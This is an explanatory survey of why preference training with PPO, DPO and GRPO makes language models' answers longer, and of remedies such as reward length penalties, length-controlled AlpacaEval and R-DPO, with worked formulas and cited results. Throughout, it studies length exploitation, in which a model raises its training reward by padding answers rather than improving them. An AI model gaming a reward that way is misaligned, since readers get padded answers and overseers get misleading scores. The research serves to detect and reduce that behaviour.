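# Length penalties and length normalization in training language models against verbosity

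## Why preference training makes answers longer, and where length can be controlled

Length penalties and length normalization are adjustments to a language model's training that discourage it from writing more than a question requires. Developers need them because preference training, the stage in which a model learns from comparisons between answers, usually makes answers longer, and part of the added text does not help the reader. Researchers use the term length exploitation for cases where longer answers raise a model's training score without a matching gain in quality. The extra text takes time to read, and generating it costs money and uses energy, both roughly in proportion to its length.

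### How a model learns from preferences

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws a token, continuing until it draws a marker that ends the answer. The answer's length, which nobody sets directly, therefore depends on how soon the end marker becomes likely. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, treats the model as a policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

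The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair holds two answers to one prompt, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, as chosen by a person or by another language model. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give each answer a score $r(x,y)$. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

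A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning.

The policy then learns to write answers with high scores while staying close to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the standard objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make $J$ as large as possible. The first term is the expected reward over the training prompts and the policy's own answers to them. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty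 on this divergence. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the answers.

It does not keep a reward model's bias from reaching the policy. The objective has an exact solution, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026) in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning, give as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

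where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value that Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used in *A Long Way to Go*, the optimal policy writes the longer answer $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times as often. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it pushes in the same direction.

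### PPO, DPO and GRPO

Three algorithms recur in work on length. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the oldest, PPO. The policy writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm computes an advantage $A_t$ for each token: how much better things went than expected. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one less. To keep each step small, PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's new probability and its probability before the update, and maximizes the average of

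$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping removes any further gain from making a token with a positive advantage more likely once its probability has risen by 20%. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The method needs a lot of memory for language models because, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, it holds four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates the expected score.

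DPO needs neither the reward model nor the value model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the optimal policy for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the policy and the reference model alone:

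$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The implicit reward $\hat r$ of an answer is high when training has made that answer more likely than it was at the start. Lowering the loss widens the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected answers, and training gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

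GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model, introduced, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value model. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and the group supplies its own yardstick:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. Take four answers to a mathematics problem, one right and three wrong, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If two of the four were right, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a right answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in the group are right. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025),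 dividing by the standard deviation favours prompts whose answers vary little in correctness, while not dividing gives less weight to hard prompts with only a few right answers.

### Two sources of excess length

Part of the excess length comes from the people or models that score the answers. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preference data: WebGPT (questions with long answers, judged by people), Stack (technical questions, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-made preferences). Answers got longer in all three. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, they sorted answers by length into 20-token bands and measured the gain within each band.

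| Preference data | Mean tokens before PPO | Mean tokens after PPO | Correlation of reward with length | Share of reward gain left within length bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.72 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.55 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.67 | 27.2% |

The last column matters most, because a correlation between reward and length proves little by itself when a longer answer may contain more information. On WebGPT, almost none of the improvement remained when answers of similar length were compared, and a reward computed from length alone reproduced most of PPO's gains as rated by a simulated judge. Stack looks better partly because its answers were already near the length limit. The preference data favored longer answers only slightly in all three cases, so the reward models learned to depend on length more than this imbalance would suggest. Tripling the KL coefficient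 did not reliably shorten answers. It cut the WebGPT average from 230 tokens to 120, but barely changed Stack's (250) and left RLCD's slightly longer (97).

The other source is arithmetic, and it would remain if every label were fair. Because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so is DPO's implicit reward. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, write the margin between winner and loser as

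$$\Delta = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w^t\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^t\mid x)}$$

with $T_w$ and $T_l$ the two lengths in tokens. Let the winner have 300 tokens and the loser 100, let training have raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01, and set $\beta = 0.1$. The policy then favours neither answer token for token, yet the margin is $0.1 \times (3 - 1) = 0.2$ in favour of the longer. Swap the lengths and it becomes −0.2. Lu and colleagues conclude that DPO overestimates the reward of long winners and underestimates that of short ones, so that it learns too much from long, plausible answers and too little from short, sound ones. To exhibit the effect they drew two subsets of 27,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, one with only longer winners and one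 with only shorter winners, and traced the implicit reward during training on each.

The sum of per-token log-ratios favours the longer answer only while those ratios are positive on average. Where training has lowered the probability of both answers, the longer one has the more negative total. The gradient also contains one term per token, so a long preferred answer generally changes the policy more at the start of training, when every pair has equal weight. A pair's weight then falls as its margin widens. The size of the length effect therefore depends on the data and the stage of training.

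*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that DPO's implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on data like its training data, but substantially on answers that the trained policy writes itself. A developer who checks only the training pairs could therefore miss the length bias where it does most harm. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) gives the growth of the margin with token count as its reason for replacing the sum over tokens with a mean.

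However, dividing by length can introduce its own bias. GRPO's standard objective already divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. In the example above, a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 receives a push of −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000. The objective therefore discourages long wrong answers only weakly and encourages short right answers most strongly. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) attributes the steady growth in answer length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, partly to this bias. It also reports the same division in many open-source versions of PPO.

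The practical size of this effect is disputed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is small in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance within a step, but pronounced in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. In GSPO, right answers come to dominate the update and responses shrink. The two accounts agree on the mechanism and imply that the same formula can lengthen answers when a model is mostly wrong and shorten them when it is mostly right.

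### Measuring quality apart from length

A shorter answer is an improvement only if its quality holds up, and researchers usually check this by asking a language model to judge. In AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, the judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length easily sways this result. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, had a win rate of 22.9% against its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked to be as detailed as possible.

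Their remedy, the length-controlled win rate, fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}_m - \mathrm{len}_b}{\mathrm{std}(\mathrm{len}_m - \mathrm{len}_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms are the general quality of model $m$ and baseline $b$, the middle term is the effect of the difference in length, and $\gamma_x$ measures how hard instruction $x$ is. Setting the middle term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers had the same length. For the GPT-4 baseline, the range of win rates between concise and detailed answers narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. The correlation with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

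The correction is partial. The detailed version of GPT-3.5 Turbo still beat the concise one by 6.2 percentage points after correction, against 5.4 before, although the gap had shrunk relative to the model's overall score. The measure also doesn't show why a concise answer loses. The judge may have missed useful content, or it may have reacted to something that tends to accompany length, such as lists. Dubois and colleagues also found that the measure can be gamed. When they cut GPT-4's weaker answers down to a few characters, the resulting set of answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%, which a safeguard in the regression lowered only to 12.2%. Most important for work on length, the measure compares answers as if they were equally long, so it cannot establish that either has the right length. A model that writes three times as much as a reader needs can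 still score well.

### How much chatbots over-answer

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured the excess directly with YapBench, a benchmark of 304 English prompts for which a very short answer suffices: 60 empty or unclear inputs that call for a brief request for clarification, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. They wrote a minimal sufficient answer for each prompt. For "Who wrote 1984?", it is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters by which its answer exceeds the minimal one, or zero if its answer is shorter. The overall index is the average of the three category medians.

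Across 76 models, the index ran from 22.7 excess characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5, with a median of about 274. GPT-5.2 scored 87, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 97, Gemini 3 Pro 226 and DeepSeek-V3.2 426. Excess length can also vary widely within a single model. GPT-5 exceeded the minimum by a median of 8.5 characters on factual questions and 272.5 on unclear inputs. Newer models tend to write slightly more, but release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation (correlation 0.21).

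Excess length is thus common but not an inevitable result of greater ability. The benchmark measures finished models, not their training, so its results do not identify the cause. Borisov and colleagues queried the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat product normally adds, and did not check whether answers were correct. They also relied on their own judgement for the minimal answers, and their ranking covers models only up to late 2025.

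### Where training can act on length

Developers can control length by repairing the reward model so that it no longer scores answers by their length, or by changing how the policy trains. Length can enter policy training at four points, including the reward and the loss. With PPO or GRPO, a developer can subtract a length penalty from the reward before the algorithm uses it. DPO has no separate reward to adjust, so the developer changes the loss, either by adding a length term or by replacing the sum over tokens with an average.

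GRPO offers a third point, the advantage, because the algorithm already compares answers to the same prompt and can also compare their lengths. Small adjustments to the reward can have large effects on the advantage. If all four answers in a group are right and one loses 0.1 points for its length, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, and the advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this small deduction as strong a signal as a lone right or wrong answer would give. The fourth point is the prompt, where a developer can state a length limit during training so that the policy learns to follow the limit it receives instead of a general preference for short answers.

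## Subtracting a length penalty from the reward in PPO

The most direct way to discourage long answers during reinforcement learning is to deduct something from the reward for every token. In PPO, this takes little more than a line of code after the reward model scores an answer, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. Singhal and colleagues tried this in 2023 on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, with the same 7-billion-parameter Llama models whose answers had grown longer under ordinary PPO. Those models are small and old by today's standards, but the experiments are still useful because they test several remedies under the same conditions and include the failures.

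### What a penalty has to work against

On WebGPT, PPO raised the average reward by 0.82 points, but only 0.02 points of that gain, or 2%, remained among answers of similar length. This estimate is imprecise because PPO lengthened the answers so much that their lengths before and after PPO hardly overlapped. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation for a model trained with a stronger KL penalty. Its total gain was much smaller (0.20 points), and 15% of it remained among answers of similar length. By either estimate, length accounts for most of the improvement.

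They then replaced the reward model with a rule that depends on length alone:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is 1 for an answer of exactly $L$ tokens and falls in proportion to the distance from $L$. The target was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD, all more than the starting model wrote. The researchers kept the KL penalty. They compared the results with the starting model using the simulated judge from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), in which 12 annotators built on OpenAI's models choose between two answers. They also ran two controls, which were the length-only reward without a KL penalty and the longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model.

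Win rates against the starting model, with mean tokens in brackets:

| Dataset | Standard PPO | Length-only reward | Length-only, no KL penalty | Longest of eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 53% (167) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 58% (248) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 51% (163) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward roughly matched the trained reward models, but this does not mean that the judge scored answers on length alone. On WebGPT, the length-only model reached 56% with answers half as long as those of standard PPO, and both controls wrote longer answers than it did and scored lower. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the length-only model's results. The penalty discourages repetitive padding, which is improbable under the reference model, so the easiest way to lengthen an answer may be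 to add plausible detail.

### The penalty and its results

The penalty itself is a term added to the reward model's score $R$:

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

Here $N$ is a reference length in tokens, and $\sigma$ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards within a batch. Multiplying by $\sigma$ keeps the penalty in proportion to the usual spread of scores, whatever scale the reward model uses. With $N = 200$, a 100-token answer gains $0.5\sigma$, a 200-token answer is unaffected, and a 300-token answer loses $0.5\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.8, the 300-token answer needs a raw score 0.8 points higher than the 100-token answer to receive the same final reward.

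Each additional token lowers the reward by $\sigma/N$, whether the answer is above or below $N$. $N$ therefore sets the size of the per-token penalty, although Singhal and colleagues describe it as a maximum length that PPO should not exceed. They set it to roughly the starting model's mean length (100 tokens on WebGPT, 200 on Stack and 50 on RLCD), so doubling the starting length lowered the reward by about one standard deviation on every dataset.

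On WebGPT and Stack, training failed to converge, meaning the reward did not rise. Other values of $N$ gave similar patterns. A variant that penalized answers only past a length threshold had similar trouble converging, and stricter constraints generally made convergence worse.

Training did succeed on RLCD, where the penalized model wrote 72 tokens on average, compared with 94 for standard PPO and 59 for the starting model. It kept roughly three quarters of standard PPO's gain in reward with little more than a third of the added length. In direct comparisons with standard PPO, the penalized model won 44% of the time, a statistically significant loss, and the starting model won 37%.

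Three other changes to PPO went through the same test. The first tripled the KL coefficient. The second replaced any answer more than 24 tokens longer than $N$ with a different one from the batch, so that no update encouraged the long answer. The third was reward scaling, which subtracts a running mean from each reward and divides by a running standard deviation. Other researchers had introduced it to stabilize training.

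Win rates against standard PPO, with mean tokens in brackets:

| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Standard PPO | 50% (230) | 50% (257) | 50% (94) |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 44% (72) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Dropping long answers | 48% (127) | failed | failed |
| Reward scaling | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |

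The length penalty did better than the alternatives where it worked at all. On RLCD, it gave the shortest answers and the highest win rate of any intervention. Reward scaling was more dependable, since it trained successfully on all three datasets. It cut WebGPT answers by 44% without a significant loss, but lost significantly on the other two datasets. No intervention brought answers back to their starting length, and all of them ended with a lower reward than standard PPO.

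### Is the reward model to blame?

Singhal and colleagues conclude that the length bias comes mainly from the reward model. Their changes to PPO shortened answers, but most of the remaining gain in reward came from length. The reward models were also not very accurate. On WebGPT, the trained reward model identified the preferred answer in only 61.5% of pairs, compared with 55.7% for always picking the longer answer. The corresponding figures were 70% and 59.6% on Stack, and 80% and 63.1% on RLCD.

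The researchers tracked each preference pair through several passes of reward-model training. On most pairs, the gap between the two answers' scores stayed near zero. Where the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not it was the preferred one. A small number of easy, length-biased pairs seems to have shaped the scores.

The best evidence for their conclusion comes from experiments that changed the reward model but not PPO. On Stack, they removed preference pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, well below the starting model's 203, and these beat standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. In another experiment, a reward model trained on harmlessness had a correlation with length of about −0.3,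 and PPO did not lengthen answers.

Other results fit less well. Balancing the WebGPT data left a reward model with 52.6% accuracy, barely better than chance, and balancing RLCD hardly changed the correlation (0.67 to 0.62). Adding pairs in which the losing answer belonged to a different prompt cut the RLCD correlation to 0.43, but PPO's answers became longer than before, at 112 tokens. DPO, which uses no separate reward model, lengthened answers on all three datasets, which suggests that the preference data or the training objective is partly responsible. Reward scaling alone nearly halved the length of WebGPT answers, so PPO's settings matter too.

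Training with the length penalty failed to converge on Stack but succeeded on RLCD. This is also hard to explain if penalties fail because the reward contains little besides length. Stack should then have been the easiest case, because more than half of its reward gain remained when answers of similar length were compared, while only 27% remained on RLCD.

*AlpacaFarm* reports that the simulated annotators used as judges choose the longer answer 64% of the time, close to the 62% for people. A model that has learned to write less can therefore lose comparisons just because its answers are shorter, so the 44% on RLCD may understate the quality of the penalized answers.

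The longest-of-eight control was partly a check for this bias. Longer samples gained no significant advantage on WebGPT or RLCD, but on Stack they won 57% of the time, almost as often as the PPO model. The longest of eight samples may also be the most rambling, which would hide a preference for length, and the two effects are hard to separate without human ratings. This does not undermine the balanced Stack result, where much shorter answers won despite any such preference. Overall, the case against the reward model is convincing for Stack but only suggestive for WebGPT and RLCD.

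### Later results with PPO

Later work shows that PPO can train with a subtractive penalty, though the gains are modest. *ODIN* (2024), a study of reward models and length, criticizes the choice of $\sigma$ as the coefficient. The deduction per token that would exactly remove the linear relation between reward and length is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,\mathrm{len})}{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{len})} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma}{s}$$

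where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and length and $s$ is the standard deviation of length. Singhal and colleagues' deduction, $\sigma/N$, equals this only if $s = \rho N$. With a correlation of 0.7 and $N = 100$, lengths would need a standard deviation of 70 tokens. If it is 35, the penalty offsets only half of the reward's dependence on length, and if it is 140, the penalty is twice as strong as necessary. Both quantities shift as the policy changes.

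*ODIN* therefore uses a constant coefficient, $R' = R - \alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y)$, and tunes $\alpha$. Its experiments used Vicuna-7B, a chat model about the same size as Singhal and colleagues' models, and compared the best score each method reached at a given answer length. This is a fairer test than a raw win rate because a shorter answer doesn't lose just for being short. The penalty improved the trade-off with both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm that has no value model. Removing the length signal from the reward model improved it more, and human raters who compared answers of similar length agreed. The penalty had fewer runs than the other methods, but the result supports Singhal and colleagues' view that the larger problem lies in the reward model.

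Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, applied Singhal and colleagues' length penalty to Llama 3 8B as a baseline for their own method. With GPT-4 as judge, their method beat plain PPO in 76%, 78% and 68% of comparisons on three sets of dialogue prompts and 66% on summaries. Against PPO with the length penalty, it won 69%, 52%, 58% and 46%. These lower win rates suggest that the penalty helped on all four, although the comparison is indirect. By the same measure, a KL penalty helped more than the length penalty on dialogue and less on summaries.

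A length penalty can also raise scores on one benchmark and lower them on another. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) applied a similar deduction to the rewards used in repeated rounds of DPO on a LLaMA 3 8B model. Answers became shorter and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose, but the score on Chat-Arena-Hard, another judged benchmark, fell.

### Why the penalty is riskier with GRPO

Newer models still write longer answers when trained against a reward model. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, and its answers on one chat benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 40.1% to 33.9% while answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens.

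An additive penalty did not solve the problem. It lowered the task reward at every strength they tried. Their explanation starts from the advantage that GRPO computes when the reward is $R + \lambda S$, where $S$ is a score that is higher for shorter answers:

$$A_i = \frac{\Delta R_i + \lambda\,\Delta S_i}{\mathrm{std}(R + \lambda S)}$$

Here $\Delta R_i$ and $\Delta S_i$ are answer $i$'s task reward and length score minus their group averages. If all answers in a group have the same task reward, $\Delta R_i$ is zero and $\lambda$ cancels, which leaves $\Delta S_i/\mathrm{std}(S)$. The advantage then depends only on length, however small $\lambda$ is. Li and colleagues instead multiply the reward by a length factor.

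*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which a length penalty first shortened the model's reasoning with little loss of accuracy, then reduced accuracy sharply as training continued. The model, Qwen3-1.7B, is a small reasoning model. It was trained on mathematics problems with the reward $c - 0.3\,\ell/L$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the length of the reasoning and $L$ is the limit of 8,192 tokens. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark with 5,553 tokens on average. After 400 steps it solved 86.8% with 3,279 tokens, and after 1,200 steps it solved 68.0% with 561 tokens.

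The deduction is at most 0.3, so a short wrong answer could not outscore a long correct one, leaving aside a separate reward for formatting. The problem comes largely from wrong answers, which get a higher reward when they are shorter. When every answer in a group is wrong, the model can learn only to make its wrong answers shorter.

Lee and colleagues calculate that the advantages in such a group of two are +1 and −1 whatever the difference in length. This contradicts their description of the advantages as growing without limit when lengths become similar. The problem is that the advantages do not shrink as the difference in length shrinks, so wrong answers of 500 and 501 tokens receive the same advantages as wrong answers of 500 and 5,000. Removing the penalty from wrong answers prevented the collapse in one of two runs.

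*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) compares three penalty coefficients and reports that the largest shortened answers fastest but lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. Early in training, longer answers were more often wrong, so shortening them did little harm to accuracy. The link between length and error weakened as training continued, but the penalty stayed the same. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) raises a more basic objection from work on query prediction, which is that a fixed penalty rewards short outputs equally whether the case is obvious or the model has guessed a popular query without using the input.

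In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the problem is the optimization, not the simplicity of the penalty. They used a crude penalty that gave zero reward to any answer over a fixed length. At the start of training, nearly half of the prompts had no rewarded answer among 16 attempts, so the model learned nothing from them. The researchers discarded prompts whose answers were all rewarded or all unrewarded, scaled advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group, and loosened the upper clipping limit. With these changes, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B wrote answers more than 70% shorter and, by their measurements, recovered its accuracy. When Li and colleagues tested the resulting model, it scored lower than the original on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition (49.5% against 52.4%), but higher on the easier MATH-500 (93.2% against 92.1%).

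Discarding groups with equal rewards helps reconcile these findings, because it removes the cases in which an additive length term dominates the advantage. Singhal and colleagues took the lack of convergence in 2023 as a sign that PPO had little but length to optimize. The newer findings suggest that a length penalty can also stall training that would succeed with better settings. Those experiments use a different algorithm and problems with checkable answers, so they cannot show which explanation holds for WebGPT and Stack.

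## Adding a length term to the DPO loss

DPO has no separate reward to penalize, so *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) builds the length penalty into the loss. Its method, length-regularized DPO (R-DPO), adds a term that depends only on how much longer the preferred response is than the rejected one. This requires one more coefficient but no extra model or data. Choosing the coefficient is difficult because the same value can leave answers as long as before in one experiment and cut them by almost two thirds in another.

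### From a penalty to a loss

The derivation replaces the reward $r(x,y)$ in the objective behind DPO with $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Each token thus lowers the reward by $\alpha$, and the KL penalty stays the same.

As before, $r$ is the reward that explains people's choices in the preference data. The deduction changes what the policy should aim for, while the choices stay as they were. Since $r - \alpha|y|$ is itself a reward, the exact solution of the standard objective applies to it:

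$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \alpha|y|}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $r$ moves the length term to the other side, where its minus becomes a plus:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The policy's probabilities already include the deduction, so one has to add it back to recover the reward on which people acted. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry model cancels $Z(x)$, as it does in DPO, and leaves

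$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

The gradient shows what the new term does. Each pair pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, with a strength proportional to

$$w = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w) - \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and plain DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With the length term at $\alpha = 0.01$ and answers of 200 and 100 tokens, the weight is $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$ if the longer answer won and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ if the shorter one won. A pair with a short winner therefore gets 2.7 times the weight of a pair with a long one. Park and colleagues compare the effect to a separate learning rate for each pair.

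The coefficient also determines how strongly people must prefer a longer answer for the ideal policy to favour it. With $\alpha = 0.01$, an extra 100 tokens lower the reward by one point, and a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. If two answers differ by 100 tokens, the ideal policy therefore favours the longer one, relative to the reference model, only if people would choose it more than 73% of the time. This threshold rises to 88% with $\alpha = 0.02$ and to above 99% with $\alpha = 0.05$.

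In an appendix, *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that the ideal R-DPO policy is the one that a fixed per-token penalty would give in reinforcement learning. But training on a fixed set of pairs may not reach that policy, and can end far from it. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the ideal policy lowers the odds of the longer of two equally good answers by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, when they differ by 100 tokens. Most experiments show far milder effects. How much R-DPO shortens answers therefore depends heavily on the pairs and on how far training goes.

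### Plus or minus?

A length penalty with a plus sign looks like a mistake, and the literature contains both signs. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, a 2024 paper from Meta and New York University, used R-DPO for comparison and reports in a footnote having to reverse the sign of the length term in Park and colleagues' loss. In their survey, Wang and colleagues write the implicit reward with $-\alpha|y|$ and accordingly describe the gradient as larger when the preferred answer is longer. With that sign, the 200-token winner in the example would have a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.27, and training would encourage length.

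The plus sign is correct. It follows from the derivation, and Park and colleagues' paper now prints it. The results in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also fit, because answers became shorter as $\alpha$ rose, which would not happen if the researchers had turned a plus into a minus. They probably worked from an earlier version of the paper that had a minus. Anyone who implements the method can check the sign on a single pair whose longer answer was preferred. The pair's weight should be below 0.5 before the first update.

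### Dialogues and summaries

Park and colleagues tested the method on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using two sets of human preferences: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and TL;DR, which contains short summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 versus 35.2 in the summaries. Yet plain DPO produced answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. A smaller $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from the reference model, made them longer still. With the length term, answers were only slightly longer than the starting model's.

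GPT-4 then compared 256 answers from each model with the preferred answers in the data. At the same $\beta$, the length term raised the win rate slightly on dialogues and lowered it slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. This is a good result for R-DPO, since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers and the penalized model wrote much shorter ones.

The paper's headline gains of 15 to 20% come from a different comparison. A developer can also shorten DPO's answers by raising $\beta$, which keeps the whole policy closer to its starting point. Park and colleagues found that runs with a small $\beta$ and a length term produced answers about as long as those from plain DPO with $\beta = 0.5$, but had higher win rates, by close to 20% on dialogues and close to 15% on summaries. The two groups of runs differ in both $\beta$ and $\alpha$, so the comparison does not isolate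 the effect of the length term. It does show that penalizing length directly is a better way to get short answers than raising $\beta$.

The KL divergence of the same runs supports this reading. The length-penalized policies had moved significantly further from the reference model than the policies with $\beta = 0.5$, although their answers were equally long. Across all runs, length and KL divergence correlated only weakly. DPO evidently changes much besides the length of a model's answers, and a strong KL penalty suppresses the useful changes along with the extra length.

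Park and colleagues also tracked training over one pass through the dialogue data. With plain DPO, answers nearly doubled in length within the first 10% of the pass, and the win rate peaked there. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising. With the penalty, answers grew little in length and the win rate improved throughout. They suggest that DPO first learns the simple pattern that longer answers are preferred, which also raises the win rate because the judge favors length, and that penalizing length helps the model learn subtler qualities. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on one pair of runs.

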